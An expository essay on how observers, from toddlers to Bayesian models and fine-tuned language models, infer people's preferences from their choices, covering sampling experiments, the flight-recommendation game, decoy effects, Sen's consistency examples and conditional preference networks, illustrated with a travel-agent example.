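Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, showed three- and four-year-olds a puppet called Squirrel. Squirrel looked into a box of toys and took out five of the same kind, such as red discs. Some children saw a box that held only discs, others saw one with half discs and half blue plastic flowers, and others saw one with only 18 percent discs. The experimenter then put a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys each time, so a child who guessed would pick the right toy 0.67 times on average.

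The second column below gives the children's averages from *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). The other columns show a calculation of how much evidence the five discs provide, comparing a puppet that takes toys at random with one that likes discs and is ten times as likely to take any particular disc as any particular flower.

| Discs in the box | Times children chose the disc (out of 2) | Probability of five discs, random puppet | Probability of five discs, disc-loving puppet | Likelihood ratio |
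|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 20 |
| 18% | 1.67 | 0.0002 | 0.15 | 810 |

Squirrel did the same thing in front of every child. Only the toys he left behind differed, and the children drew a stronger conclusion when discs were rarer.

When the box held only discs, the children still chose the disc slightly more often than chance, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that these children may have thought Squirrel could have taken nothing at all. In that case, taking five discs would show that he preferred discs to no toy. Similarly, when a customer flies JetBlue from a town that no other airline serves, her agent learns that she would rather fly JetBlue than stay at home, but not how she compares it with Delta.

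Toddlers take scarcity into account too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a second experiment, in which children aged 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box where that kind made up either 18 or 82 percent of the toys. The adult played happily with the toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind was scarce. Kushnir and colleagues report that consistent choices, time spent with the toys and positive attention to them were not enough by themselves for toddlers to infer a preference. *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World* (Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up with 10-month-olds, whose looking times indicated that they also attended to such proportions.

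A travel agent who ignores how many flights each airline runs could easily judge a customer's preferences less accurately than the toddlers did. If JetBlue runs 82 percent of the flights from the customer's airport, someone who pays no attention to the airline will book it five times in a row 37 percent of the time, so five JetBlue bookings are weak evidence of loyalty. If it runs 18 percent, this will happen by chance for about one such customer in 5,300.

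Even then, the agent can't be sure that she likes the airline, because the few JetBlue flights may also be the only nonstop ones.

### How adults rank other people's choices

Adults often have to deal with this mixing of features. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with an eggplant sandwich, she may love eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie and put up with the eggplant.

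To see how people weigh such possibilities, Jern and colleagues gave 85 university students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed the bags of candy that someone could have taken and the bag she took, which always included candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X.

They ranked the cards showing only one bag lowest, since the person had no other bag to choose. They also ranked a card low if the person had taken a bag with X and three other candies over a bag with a single candy, because almost anyone would. Their highest-ranked card showed someone who took a single X when she could have taken a single A, B, C or D.

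Jern and colleagues compared this order with the predictions of a model that works much like the travel agent's calculation. It adds up the value of the candies in each bag, assumes that people usually but not always take the bag with the highest total, and uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to the values. The rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98, where 1 means identical orders.

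They also tried using only part of the rule. One version ranked a choice by how likely it would be if X were the person's favourite, ignoring how likely it would be otherwise. An agent makes the same mistake when it confuses the likelihood with the posterior. This version's correlation with the students' order was −0.51, so it tended to put the cards in the opposite order. For example, a person with only one bag to choose from is certain to take it whether or not she loves X, so taking it is no evidence that she does.

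About half of the students saw electric shocks on their cards instead of candies, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. This reverses some of the conclusions. Someone who accepts shocks A and X together, when she could have had shock B alone, probably finds both bearable. The model still predicted the average order well, with a correlation of 0.90, but the students agreed less with one another. For 21 of the 39 whose answers Jern and colleagues analysed, a rule based on one simple property of the choice, such as the number of shocks accepted, did at least as well as the full model. Fares and stops are also things that people put up with, so observers may reason less carefully about them than about candy.

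A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a comparison that an older theory could not settle. One person took a bag with candies X and A, and left two bags with two candies each. Another took a bag with only X, and left two bags with one candy each. The first person gave up more candies to get X, which suggests that she likes it more, but she may have chosen the bag for A. Participants judged that the second person liked X more, as the model predicted. The nonstop JetBlue flight is like the bag with X and A, since the traveller may have chosen it for either feature.

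### Three flights, five rounds and no explanations

Qiu and colleagues turned FlightPref into a game in which the customer never explains anything. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights and recommends one. The computer-simulated customer then reveals whether the recommendation was right and which flight she wanted. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, she may strongly or weakly prefer high values, strongly or weakly prefer low values, or have no preference. This gives 624 possible customers, excluding the one with no preferences at all. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it how it had done.

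They illustrate the game with two rounds, leaving out departure times:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 10 h 15 min, two stops, $100 | 5 h 20 min, one stop, $290 |
| Flight 2 | 4 h 24 min, nonstop, $750 | 10 h 45 min, two stops, $150 |
| Flight 3 | 7 h 13 min, one stop, $370 | 5 h 5 min, one stop, $370 |
| The user wants | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |

Her first choice has at least three explanations. Flight 2 is the fastest, it is the only nonstop, and it costs the most, which some of these users like. Her second choice rules out the explanation that she only wanted to avoid stops and save money. Flights 1 and 3 have the same number of stops, but she chose Flight 3, paying $80 more to arrive 15 minutes sooner. She must either care about duration or like high fares.

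Qiu and colleagues wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that does this reasoning exactly. It begins with all 624 users equally likely. After each choice, it discards every user who would have wanted a different flight and divides the probability equally among those who remain. To make a recommendation, it scores the new flights with the average weights of the remaining users. Qiu and colleagues treat its accuracy as the best that any assistant could achieve.

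The model picks the right flight 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. So even a travel agent who makes no mistakes in reasoning and knows every kind of customer he could meet would still book the wrong flight about four times in ten after seeing one choice.

The reason is that one choice rules out too few users. If each of the three flights is the favourite of a third of the users, a single choice leaves 208 of the 624, and they disagree about many of the flights they might see next. Even five choices can't identify everyone, because they can produce at most 3^5 = 243 different records, and there are 544 kinds of user that some choice could tell apart. The remaining 80 users have weights exactly half as large as another user's and always make the same choices as that user. The assistant still reaches 81 percent because the users who remain after five choices agree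 about most new flights.

The 81 percent is not comparable with the 59.1 percent that Lin and colleagues' model scored in FlightPref. The customers in FlightPref had weights on eight features rather than four, and the model usually had only a few requests to learn from.

### People and untrained models

Qiu and colleagues gave the same task to human participants and to eight language models that had no special training for it. The number in a model's name, such as 9B, is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

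| Assistant | Year of model | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2024 | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 45% | 51% |
| People | | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | | 58% | 81% |

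These models are old now, and several are small, so the table doesn't show how current ones would do. Five of the tested models gained three points or less from four more rounds of evidence. Llama 3 70B improved the most, and after five rounds it did as well as the Bayesian Assistant did after one.

The human participants, who assisted only 48 of the 624 users, improved by eight points. People did poorly here, although students' rankings in the candy experiment matched a Bayesian model almost perfectly. The students only had to compare simple choices shown side by side, while an assistant in the flight game has to combine several choices, each involving four features, and then apply the result to new flights.

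Qiu and colleagues checked several explanations for the models' poor results. They asked the models to reason step by step, described the flights purely in numbers, and extended the game to 30 rounds. None of these changes helped much. Two members of the team, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), add in their summary, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

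That rule works well for real people but not for the simulated users, who are as likely to prefer high fares as low ones. When Qiu and colleagues had 500 people choose flights for themselves, the untrained models did well after one round but didn't improve after that. They were probably relying on what most travellers want. An assistant can therefore recommend good flights to many customers without learning anything about them individually. To test whether it has learned about a particular customer, a tester has to check whether its recommendations improve as she makes more choices, or try it on customers with unusual tastes.

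### Training on guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further on example games, ten for each simulated user. They made two versions of the examples. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant already knows the user's preferences and always recommends the flight she wants. In *Bayesian teaching*, the recommendations come from the Bayesian Assistant and are often wrong in the early rounds.

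The models trained on the guesses did better than those trained on the correct answers. All scores below are from the final round. Training used only flights, so the hotel and shopping scores show how well it carried over.

| Model | Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
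| Llama 3 8B | none | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| | correct answers | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

A trainee travel agent might learn better from a good reasoner's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the correct answers. Of every seven customers who click on the nonstop JetBlue flight without comment, one is loyal to JetBlue and six want a nonstop. Suppose all seven are next offered a one-stop JetBlue flight or a nonstop Delta flight. A trainee who studies the correct answers sees one JetBlue and six Deltas, although the customers' records up to that point are identical. Nothing in those records explains the difference, but he may try to find an explanation anyway. If he studies the reasoner's guesses instead, he sees Delta seven times,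 which is the best recommendation for anyone with that record.

With enough examples, the first trainee would also learn to say Delta, because Delta is usually the right answer. So the advantage may come partly from learning the same thing from less noisy examples. Qiu and colleagues had expected that imitating the guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its view as evidence came in. They tested two rival explanations and report that neither could account for the result.

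An option set is more informative when its flights differ in only one feature. Before training, Gemma learned no more from the informative sets than from the others. After training, it learned more from the informative sets, and the difference was larger for the version trained on Bayesian guesses than for the version trained on answers.

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance from downtown, price, rating and amenities in place of the flight features. Web shopping is a stricter test because it uses real products with long descriptions, and a user might want a shirt that is machine washable or comes in size XL. Listing every preference a shopper might have would be hard, so Qiu and colleagues built no Bayesian Assistant for this task. Flight training still helped, though models trained directly on shopping data did better. Training on guesses beat training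 on answers by a smaller margin than with hotels, only three points for Qwen.

### Whether the trained model uses beliefs about the user

A model could score well in this game without estimating what the user wants. Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such estimates inside Qiu and colleagues' models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They define a model's *belief* as a set of probabilities for the user's possible weights, and they try to read it from the numbers the model computes as it processes the conversation.

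The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the one trained on correct answers did so 69 percent of the time. These figures measure agreement with an ideal reasoner that is itself often wrong about the user. When the first model disagreed, it usually recommended the flight that the Bayesian Assistant ranked second. The other model's disagreements were spread more evenly, with more of them on the flight ranked last.

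To look for beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues used *probes*, simple statistical formulas that they fitted to predict the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities from a model's internal numbers. These models process text in a series of 42 layers. In both trained models, the probes began to recover the probabilities at around layers 15 to 25, and did so more accurately in the model trained on Bayesian guesses. In the untrained model, the probes found almost nothing.

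But a probe can find information that a model never uses. So Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the model's beliefs to see whether its recommendations changed too. They averaged the internal numbers from conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for low prices, and blended this average into the internal numbers from other conversations. If the model uses its beliefs, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would. They gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same, so a model that ignored the new belief would score about 0.5.

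The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, and the one trained on correct answers scored 0.52. Random changes of the same size had hardly any effect, which is good evidence that the content of the inserted belief made the difference. But the evidence is partial. Even at 0.77, many recommendations didn't follow the belief, and the researchers had to alter eight layers and more than 30 text positions at once because changing one place did nothing. In the highest layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

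Exchanging beliefs between the two models gave similar results. The model trained on correct answers scored 0.61 with the beliefs of the model trained on Bayesian guesses, up from 0.52 with its own. The reverse exchange lowered the score of the model trained on Bayesian guesses from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore explain some of the gap between the models, but the model trained on correct answers also makes less use of its beliefs.

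Tsvilodub and colleagues confirmed this by reading out each model's beliefs and calculating the rest with the ordinary scoring formula. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose by only 0.02, to 0.86, so the model was already using nearly all the information the probe could read. For the other model, it rose by 0.09, to 0.78. Qiu and colleagues had found something similar without reading a model's internals. They had the user ask a model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from those ratings. The result was generally better than the model's own recommendation. An assistant may therefore infer a customer's preferences more accurately than its recommendations suggest.

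### What the flight game assumes

Every simulated user keeps the same four weights throughout the game, so an early choice is as good a guide to the next flight as a recent one. The game therefore can't test whether an assistant would notice that a user wants different things on business trips and on holiday.

The simulated users also never make a mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that real people have false beliefs, plan badly and choose inconsistently over time, and that a method that assumes nearly perfect choices can produce wrong conclusions. The Bayesian Assistant's rule for ruling out possible users is especially vulnerable to such mistakes. If someone taps the wrong flight, her true preferences get a probability of zero, and no later choice can raise it.

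The travel agent can become too sure of a customer's preferences if he ignores mistakes. Suppose his silent customer comes back and books a one-stop JetBlue flight at $250, although a one-stop American flight costs $210. If customers never make mistakes, she must be loyal, since both of the other types would have saved the $40. If customers pick the wrong flight one time in twenty, the probability that she is loyal is 0.76. The model that Jern and colleagues tested allows for such mistakes, and in their third experiment they found that people also don't expect others to choose perfectly.

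Every assistant scored lower with the 500 real people than with the simulated users, because people's choices sometimes contradicted the preferences they had stated. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant they had learned from. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that when one of a simulated user's choices was random, it did not significantly change how often the trained models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant, but when three were random, they agreed less often.

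Finally, the user says which flight she wants but never why. This makes choices easier to study, but she can't explain, for example, that she chose a flight only to use up a voucher, which would be the quickest way to correct a wrong conclusion.

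## Business trips and holidays: preferences that depend on the situation

Unlike the simulated users in the flight game, a real traveller may have no single set of weights for the agent to find. Suppose she has no feelings about airlines and will pay $200 to avoid a stop on the way to a meeting, but only $50 on the way to a beach. She sees the same three flights for both trips:

| Flight | Her score, business trip | Her score, holiday |
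|---|---|---|
| JetBlue, nonstop, $340 | −140 | −290 |
| American, one stop, $210 | −210 | −210 |
| Delta, one stop, $260 | −260 | −260 |

The traveller asks for JetBlue when she is working and American when she is not. Her options are the same in both cases, but the weights she uses to choose between them change. The earlier traveller stopped wanting JetBlue because Delta had started to fly nonstop, which changed her options but not her weights.

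An agent who assumes fixed weights can't explain the second case. The first request implies that J + N is greater than 130, but the second implies that it is less. If he discards every set of weights that conflicts with a choice, he has none left. If he averages the two trips, he gets N = 125, which is just too low to justify the JetBlue fare, so he always books American, which is the wrong choice for all her business trips.

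Her willingness to pay for a nonstop flight is a *conditional preference*, one that holds only when some condition is met. One could also say that her preferences never change, because "a nonstop flight to a meeting" and "a nonstop flight to a beach" are different products, and she has always valued the first at $200 extra and the second at $50. Economists have argued for decades about the limits of this kind of redescription.

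### One apple or two

The argument owes much to the economist Amartya Sen. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, claims that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without looking beyond them, to her objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell two of his examples. In one, a fruit tray reaches a party guest with several pears and a single apple on it, and he takes a pear. If the tray had held two apples, he would have taken an apple. In the other, a woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee, but when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home. (Sen's own version has tea and cocaine.)

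Both people break Chernoff's condition, a very weak rule. If someone chooses one option and rejects another, she shouldn't switch to the rejected one just because the list has become longer. But neither person is being unreasonable, because the guest thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind, and the woman has learned something about the man.

A traveller can behave like the guest. Suppose her colleagues see her expenses, so she never takes the most expensive flight available. Otherwise, she likes Delta enough to pay $50 more for it than for American. When JetBlue, Delta and American are all available, JetBlue is the most expensive and she takes Delta. If JetBlue sells out, Delta becomes the most expensive, and she takes American. An agent who had concluded from her first choice that she prefers Delta to American would then book the wrong ticket, even though the only change was the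 loss of a flight she didn't want.

The woman's case has a travel version. A traveller avoids a one-stop flight because she is afraid of missing the connection. Then a second itinerary appears on the screen, with the same first leg and a later connecting flight. She books the original one-stop flight because she now knows she wouldn't be stranded if she missed the connection.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate these cases because only the guest's reason refers to the list itself. The woman cares what kind of man she is with, and the nervous traveller cares about being stranded. Neither concern is about the list, which only gave them information. So the agent can record "worries about missed connections" as an ordinary preference and use it on any screen, but he has to check the other fares each time to apply "never takes the most expensive flight".

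In Blumberg and Hawthorne's account of "want", the alternatives could change whether a sentence was true without changing the traveller's scores. In Sen's cases, the alternatives change how good an option is for her.

### An option that nobody chooses

The guest and the woman could both explain their choices. In a well-known experiment, people's choices changed with the list of options for reasons they would be unlikely to give. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose within each of six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. The options in each category had two attributes. The target was better on one, and its competitor was better on the other. Some students also saw a *decoy*, which was plainly worse than the target but not plainly worse than the competitor.

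Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but they made the targets more popular. The share of students who chose a certain car was 44 percent without a decoy and 66 percent with a decoy that was even worse on that car's weak point. Most models of choice at the time ruled this out because they implied that a new option can't make an existing one more popular.

Huber and colleagues suggest several explanations. In their beer example, the target costs 80 cents less than its competitor but scores 20 points lower for quality. Adding a decoy of even lower quality widens the range of scores from 20 points to 30, which may make the 20-point gap look smaller. Or people may easily see that the target beats the decoy and choose it without comparing further.

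The effect was much smaller when the same people chose twice. Two weeks later, 93 of the students repeated the task without the decoys. The target's share was 53 percent without a decoy and 56 percent with one. Huber and colleagues think many students remembered and repeated their first answers.

An airline could try this on the traveller's screen by listing a second nonstop JetBlue flight at $390 beside the one at $340. If the trick worked, some people who would have taken American would ask for the $340 JetBlue flight instead. The agent would conclude that they were willing to pay $130 more for it, though they wouldn't have been before they saw the $390 flight.

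Later researchers often failed to find the effect. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or recognize by name, and the effect appeared in none of them. In one study, people chose between photographs of an average hotel room at $120 and a very nice one at $180. Adding a less attractive room at $180 changed the share who chose the very nice room from 70 percent to 67 percent. In another, adding a cup of watered-down grape drink made ordinary grape drink less popular, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

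Frederick and colleagues suspected that decoys work mainly when every attribute is a number. They tested this with gambles, showing the chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel. The target was a risky gamble with a large prize, and the competitor was a safer one with a small prize.

| How people saw the chance of winning | Chose the target, no decoy | Chose the target, with decoy |
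|---|---|---|
| Percentage, first experiment | 14% | 28% |
| Wheel, first experiment | 24% | 26% |
| Percentage, second experiment | 21% | 37% |
| Wheel, second experiment | 34% | 35% |

*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 succeeded reliably. Verbal descriptions and pictures again made it smaller. Even with gambles, *The attraction effect and its explanations* (Castillo, 2017) found a weaker effect than earlier work had suggested. It also found large differences between people.

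The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson doesn't find the failures surprising. In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, he argues that a decoy has little effect when people have stronger reasons for choosing, or when they don't notice that it is worse than the target. He maintains that the effect often appears in well-designed studies where price is an attribute.

A list of flights resembles both kinds of experiment. Fares and stops are numbers, like the percentages in the gambles, but an airline is a brand, like the popcorn and mints in the studies where decoys failed. We can't safely assume that a $390 decoy has no effect on what travellers ask for, or that it has a large one.

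### Preferences made up on the spot

Decoys are part of the case for a broader claim, which the psychologist Paul Slovic made in 1995, that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. On this view, a traveller may never have settled how much a nonstop flight is worth to her. She decides while looking at the screen, and what it shows affects her answer. An agent that tries to infer her weights from her request may therefore be looking for numbers that didn't exist before she saw the options.

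The experiments support a limited version of this claim. When Huber and colleagues' students chose again without the decoys, they repeated about four choices in five. Memory probably explains some of this consistency, so it is hard to say how much came from preferences they already had. Of the 109 choices that changed, 63 percent fitted the decoy's predicted effect and 37 percent went the other way, so the students also changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the decoys.

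There should also be more room for construction when the decision is close. Take two travellers with J = 0, one with N = 135 and the other with N = 600. Both ask for the JetBlue flight. The first prefers it to American by only $5, so a decoy, a tiring morning or the order of the list could change her mind, but these are unlikely to change the second traveller's. The agent hears the same sentence from both, so he can't tell which of them would still make that request if the screen had shown the flights differently.

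### How much redescription is too much

Economists who want to keep the assumption of consistent preferences can answer Sen by describing the options more fully than "an apple" and "a pear". The guest is then choosing between "the last apple" and "a pear" on one tray, and between "an apple with another left over" and "a pear" on the other. He ranks these three options in the same order throughout.

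Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They write (x, A) for choosing option x from list A. For each option, they group together the lists from which choosing it is the same sort of act in all relevant respects. Taking an apple from a tray of two apples and six pears is the same sort of act as taking one from a tray of two apples and seven pears, but taking the only apple is a different sort of act. They then replace each option with one new option per group of lists and apply the usual tests of consistency to these new options.

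At one extreme, no list makes a difference, and the method reduces to the original theory, which the guest's choices violate. At the other, every list makes a difference, so each option is described together with the full list it appears on, and no pattern of choices can count as inconsistent.

The traveller's three flights show how the theory loses content along the way. She might see all three flights or any two of them, which makes four possible screens. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways of choosing one flight from each. Suppose she is never indifferent:

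| How the agent describes an option | Patterns that count as consistent, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The flight | 6 |
| The flight, and whether it is the dearest on the screen | 10 |
| The flight, and everything else on the screen | 24 |

The second description explains the traveller who worries about her expenses, but it still rules out 14 patterns. If she took JetBlue over American, JetBlue over Delta, and then Delta when she saw all three, the agent would know that this explanation was wrong. Under the third description, he could never find out that he was wrong or predict her choices, because he could learn nothing from her choice on one screen about her choice on any other.

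So redescribing the options can be a serious reply to Sen, provided that something other than the choices limits how they are redescribed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that replying this way concedes his main point. An economist has to know about the guest's manners, which are not part of the guest's choices, to decide that "the last apple" is a different option from "an apple". Redescribing a flight chosen because of a decoy as "the $340 JetBlue flight with a more expensive one beside it" would restore consistency too. But the guest would stand by his reason if someone pointed it out, while few travellers would say that they want to pay more for a flight because there is a worse one next to it.

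Knowing a norm isn't always enough to predict what someone will choose. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that people break norms when they want something enough, so they object to treating the last apple as an option the polite guest can't have. A man who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. Similarly, the traveller who avoids the most expensive fare might take it to reach a sick relative.

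The same problem arises for researchers who train language models on people's preferences between two answers. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues start from another of Sen's distinctions, between *basic* judgments, which a person means to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic ones. Most preferences between answers are non-basic. For example, the best answer to "Why is the sky blue?" depends on whether a physicist or a five-year-old is asking. The researchers used a language model to write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. A program that scores answers matched the intended preference 51 percent of the time without the context, which is about chance, and 87 percent with it.

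They also prove that the error in predicting a preference is at most the error that remains once the context is known plus the error from guessing the context wrongly. If the context states the answer, as in "The preferred response is B", no error remains once it is known, but guessing the context becomes as hard as the original problem.

"Business trip" is a much better description than that. The agent can usually find out the purpose of a trip before the traveller chooses a flight, and one description covers dozens of bookings. If she starts choosing one-stop flights to meetings, he can see that the description no longer explains her choices.

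### A map of conditional preferences

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) proposes a diagram, called a conditional preference network, that an agent can use to record what a preference depends on. Each point stands for something that can vary, such as the ticket, and an arrow from one point to another means that preferences about the second depend on the first. Each point has a table of preferences, which apply when all else is equal.

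That last condition makes "nonstop for work and cheap for holidays" harder to draw than it sounds. If all else is equal, including the fare, this traveller would rather fly nonstop on holiday too. If all else is equal, including the stops, she would rather pay less for a business trip. What changes is which one she gives up to get the other. The simplest way to draw this is to treat the two kinds of ticket as the choice:

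**Purpose of trip → Ticket → Luggage**

**Airline** (no arrows)

| Point | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Work | Dear nonstop over cheap one-stop |
| Ticket | Holiday | Cheap one-stop over dear nonstop |
| Luggage | Nonstop | Checked bag over hand luggage |
| Luggage | One stop | Hand luggage over checked bag |
| Airline | None | No preference |

She likes to check a bag unless it might miss a connection. To find her best trip, the agent follows the arrows in the network. If the trip is for work, the best ticket is nonstop, so the best luggage is a checked bag. As *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) explains, this search is fast whenever the arrows don't form a loop. Deciding which of any two trips she would prefer can be far slower, because no known method handles every large network quickly. The network may also not settle the comparison,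 since it contains no amounts of money. For example, the agent can't use it to work out whether she would still fly nonstop for work at $900.

Suppose the agent has an empty network and knows only that the traveler is flying to a meeting. She looks at the three flights and says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight."

| Entry | If she chose it for the nonstop | If she chose it for the airline |
|---|---|---|
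| Ticket, work | Dear nonstop over cheap one-stop | Blank |
| Ticket, holiday | Blank | Blank |
| Luggage, both conditions | Blank | Blank |
| Airline | Blank | JetBlue over the others |

The request doesn't fill any entry by itself, because each entry compares options with all else equal, and the JetBlue flight differs from the others on this screen in both the ticket and the airline. If she has a definite preference about each, there are four possible combinations, and the request excludes only the one in which she prefers both the cheap ticket and another airline. This is the same conclusion as J + N > 130, but without dollar amounts. The agent also doesn't know where the arrows go. For example, she may prefer JetBlue only when she travels for work, because her employer has a discount there.

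A longer conversation can fill in more of the network. Nicholas Asher, Elise Bonzon and Alex Lascarides in 2010, and Anaïs Cadilhac and colleagues in 2011, worked on extracting such structures from dialogue. Suppose the agent tells the traveller that Delta has a nonstop flight an hour later, and she says, "That would do just as well." She doesn't mention the airline or the number of stops, but together with the agent's offer, her reply shows that she has no strong preference for JetBlue and that she probably made her original request because the flight was nonstop.

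Suppose she then adds, "If this were a holiday I'd change planes and save the money." He now knows that her preference depends on the kind of trip, and that on holiday she would change planes to save money. She has never booked a holiday with him, and he could not have learned this from any number of business bookings.

### Separating the person from the occasion

Two studies from 2026 try to automate this separation. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that systems that learn a user's preferences mix up stable traits with what the user needed at the time. They use data on people's choices between two answers from a language model, and treat each conversation as an episode.

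Their system, also called EpiPersona, estimates what sort of person would have made each past choice. The estimate is a list of numbers, which the system replaces with the closest entry from a limited set shared by all users. Two people who want brief answers, one about work and the other about shopping, may therefore get the same entry. Mapping many different choices to a few shared entries is meant to remove the details of the occasion. A user's *persona* is the collection of entries from her past choices. The system combines the persona with the new conversation to predict which answer she will prefer.

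Zhang and colleagues tested it on people and conversations that it hadn't seen in training. One dataset, Prism, contains choices by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other, Arena, comes from a public website for comparing models. In the main test, one version of EpiPersona wrote a description of what the user would want, and a separate language model used it to choose between two answers:

| Information given to the judging model | Prism | Arena |
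|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.3% | 64.4% |
| Best rival method's description | 57.5% | 64.9% |
| EpiPersona's description | 59.4% | 66.1% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The improvements are small, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for EpiPersona and its best rivals overlap on both datasets, so EpiPersona may not be better than they are. In general, knowing about the user helped surprisingly little, since the judge could make most of its correct predictions from the answers alone.

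All the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared did worse when the current conversation was unlike the user's earlier ones. EpiPersona's accuracy fell by 0.043, while that of two other methods fell by 0.178 and 0.144. We would expect a smaller drop if EpiPersona had learned something about the person that carries over from one occasion to another. The result doesn't prove this, because nobody asked the users which of their preferences were stable.

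If the agent has only seen a traveller book ten business trips, "she pays for nonstop flights" and "she pays for nonstop flights when she is working" predict all ten bookings equally well, so no design can tell from those bookings which is true. A system that shares what it learns across users can fall back on how similar people behave on holiday. That is a sensible prior, but it is based on other people's behaviour.

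The other study deals with situations that change during a conversation. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a shopping assistant for virtual stores that uses a language model able to interpret pictures. (This Lin is not the FlightPref author.) The assistant first estimates whether the section the customer is viewing suits her. If she mentions hiking while looking at formal wear, it describes the kind of section she probably needs, finds the closest match in the store and takes her there.

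It then uses a likelihood ratio to work out what she wants in that section. For each item, it estimates how probable her words would be if she wanted the item and if she didn't. In one example, a customer agrees that some blue jeans are the right size but asks for other options. She would be unlikely to say that if she wanted the jeans, so they move down the ranking, and she eventually accepts some grey trousers. With flights, if a traveller who wants the JetBlue flight asks "Is there anything else?" one time in five, and a traveller who doesn't want it asks three times in five, the question cuts the odds that she wants it to a third of what they were.

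The researchers tested the assistant on two collections of shopping dialogues and counted how often its first suggestion was the right item:

| Assistant | SIMMC 2.1 | SCREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model with ordinary training | 29.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | 29.2% | 35.1% |
| Full *Where and What* assistant | 38.8% | 39.4% |
| Without the step that chooses a section | 33.7% | 30.3% |
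| Without the likelihood ratio | 31.9% | 34.0% |

Both steps helped. But the more than 20,000 conversations in SCREEN are synthetic, and the researchers balanced the test so that half the dialogues required a move to another section. Real customers may need to move less often, in which case the first step would help less.

A wrong guess about the situation also makes the assistant's suggestions less accurate. Its first suggestion was correct 40.0 percent of the time when it had picked the right section and 29.8 percent when it had picked the wrong one. The travel agent faces the same risk even if he knows both of his client's sets of weights exactly. If he mistakes her business trip for a holiday, he books American, which is worth $70 less to her than JetBlue. If he mistakes her holiday for a business trip, he books JetBlue, which is worth $80 less to her than American.

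## Assistants that store what users ask for

A travel agent who remembers a customer can check what sort of trip she is taking before relying on what she said last time. Many software assistants now also save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. A *stored preference* is a note of what a user likes or dislikes.

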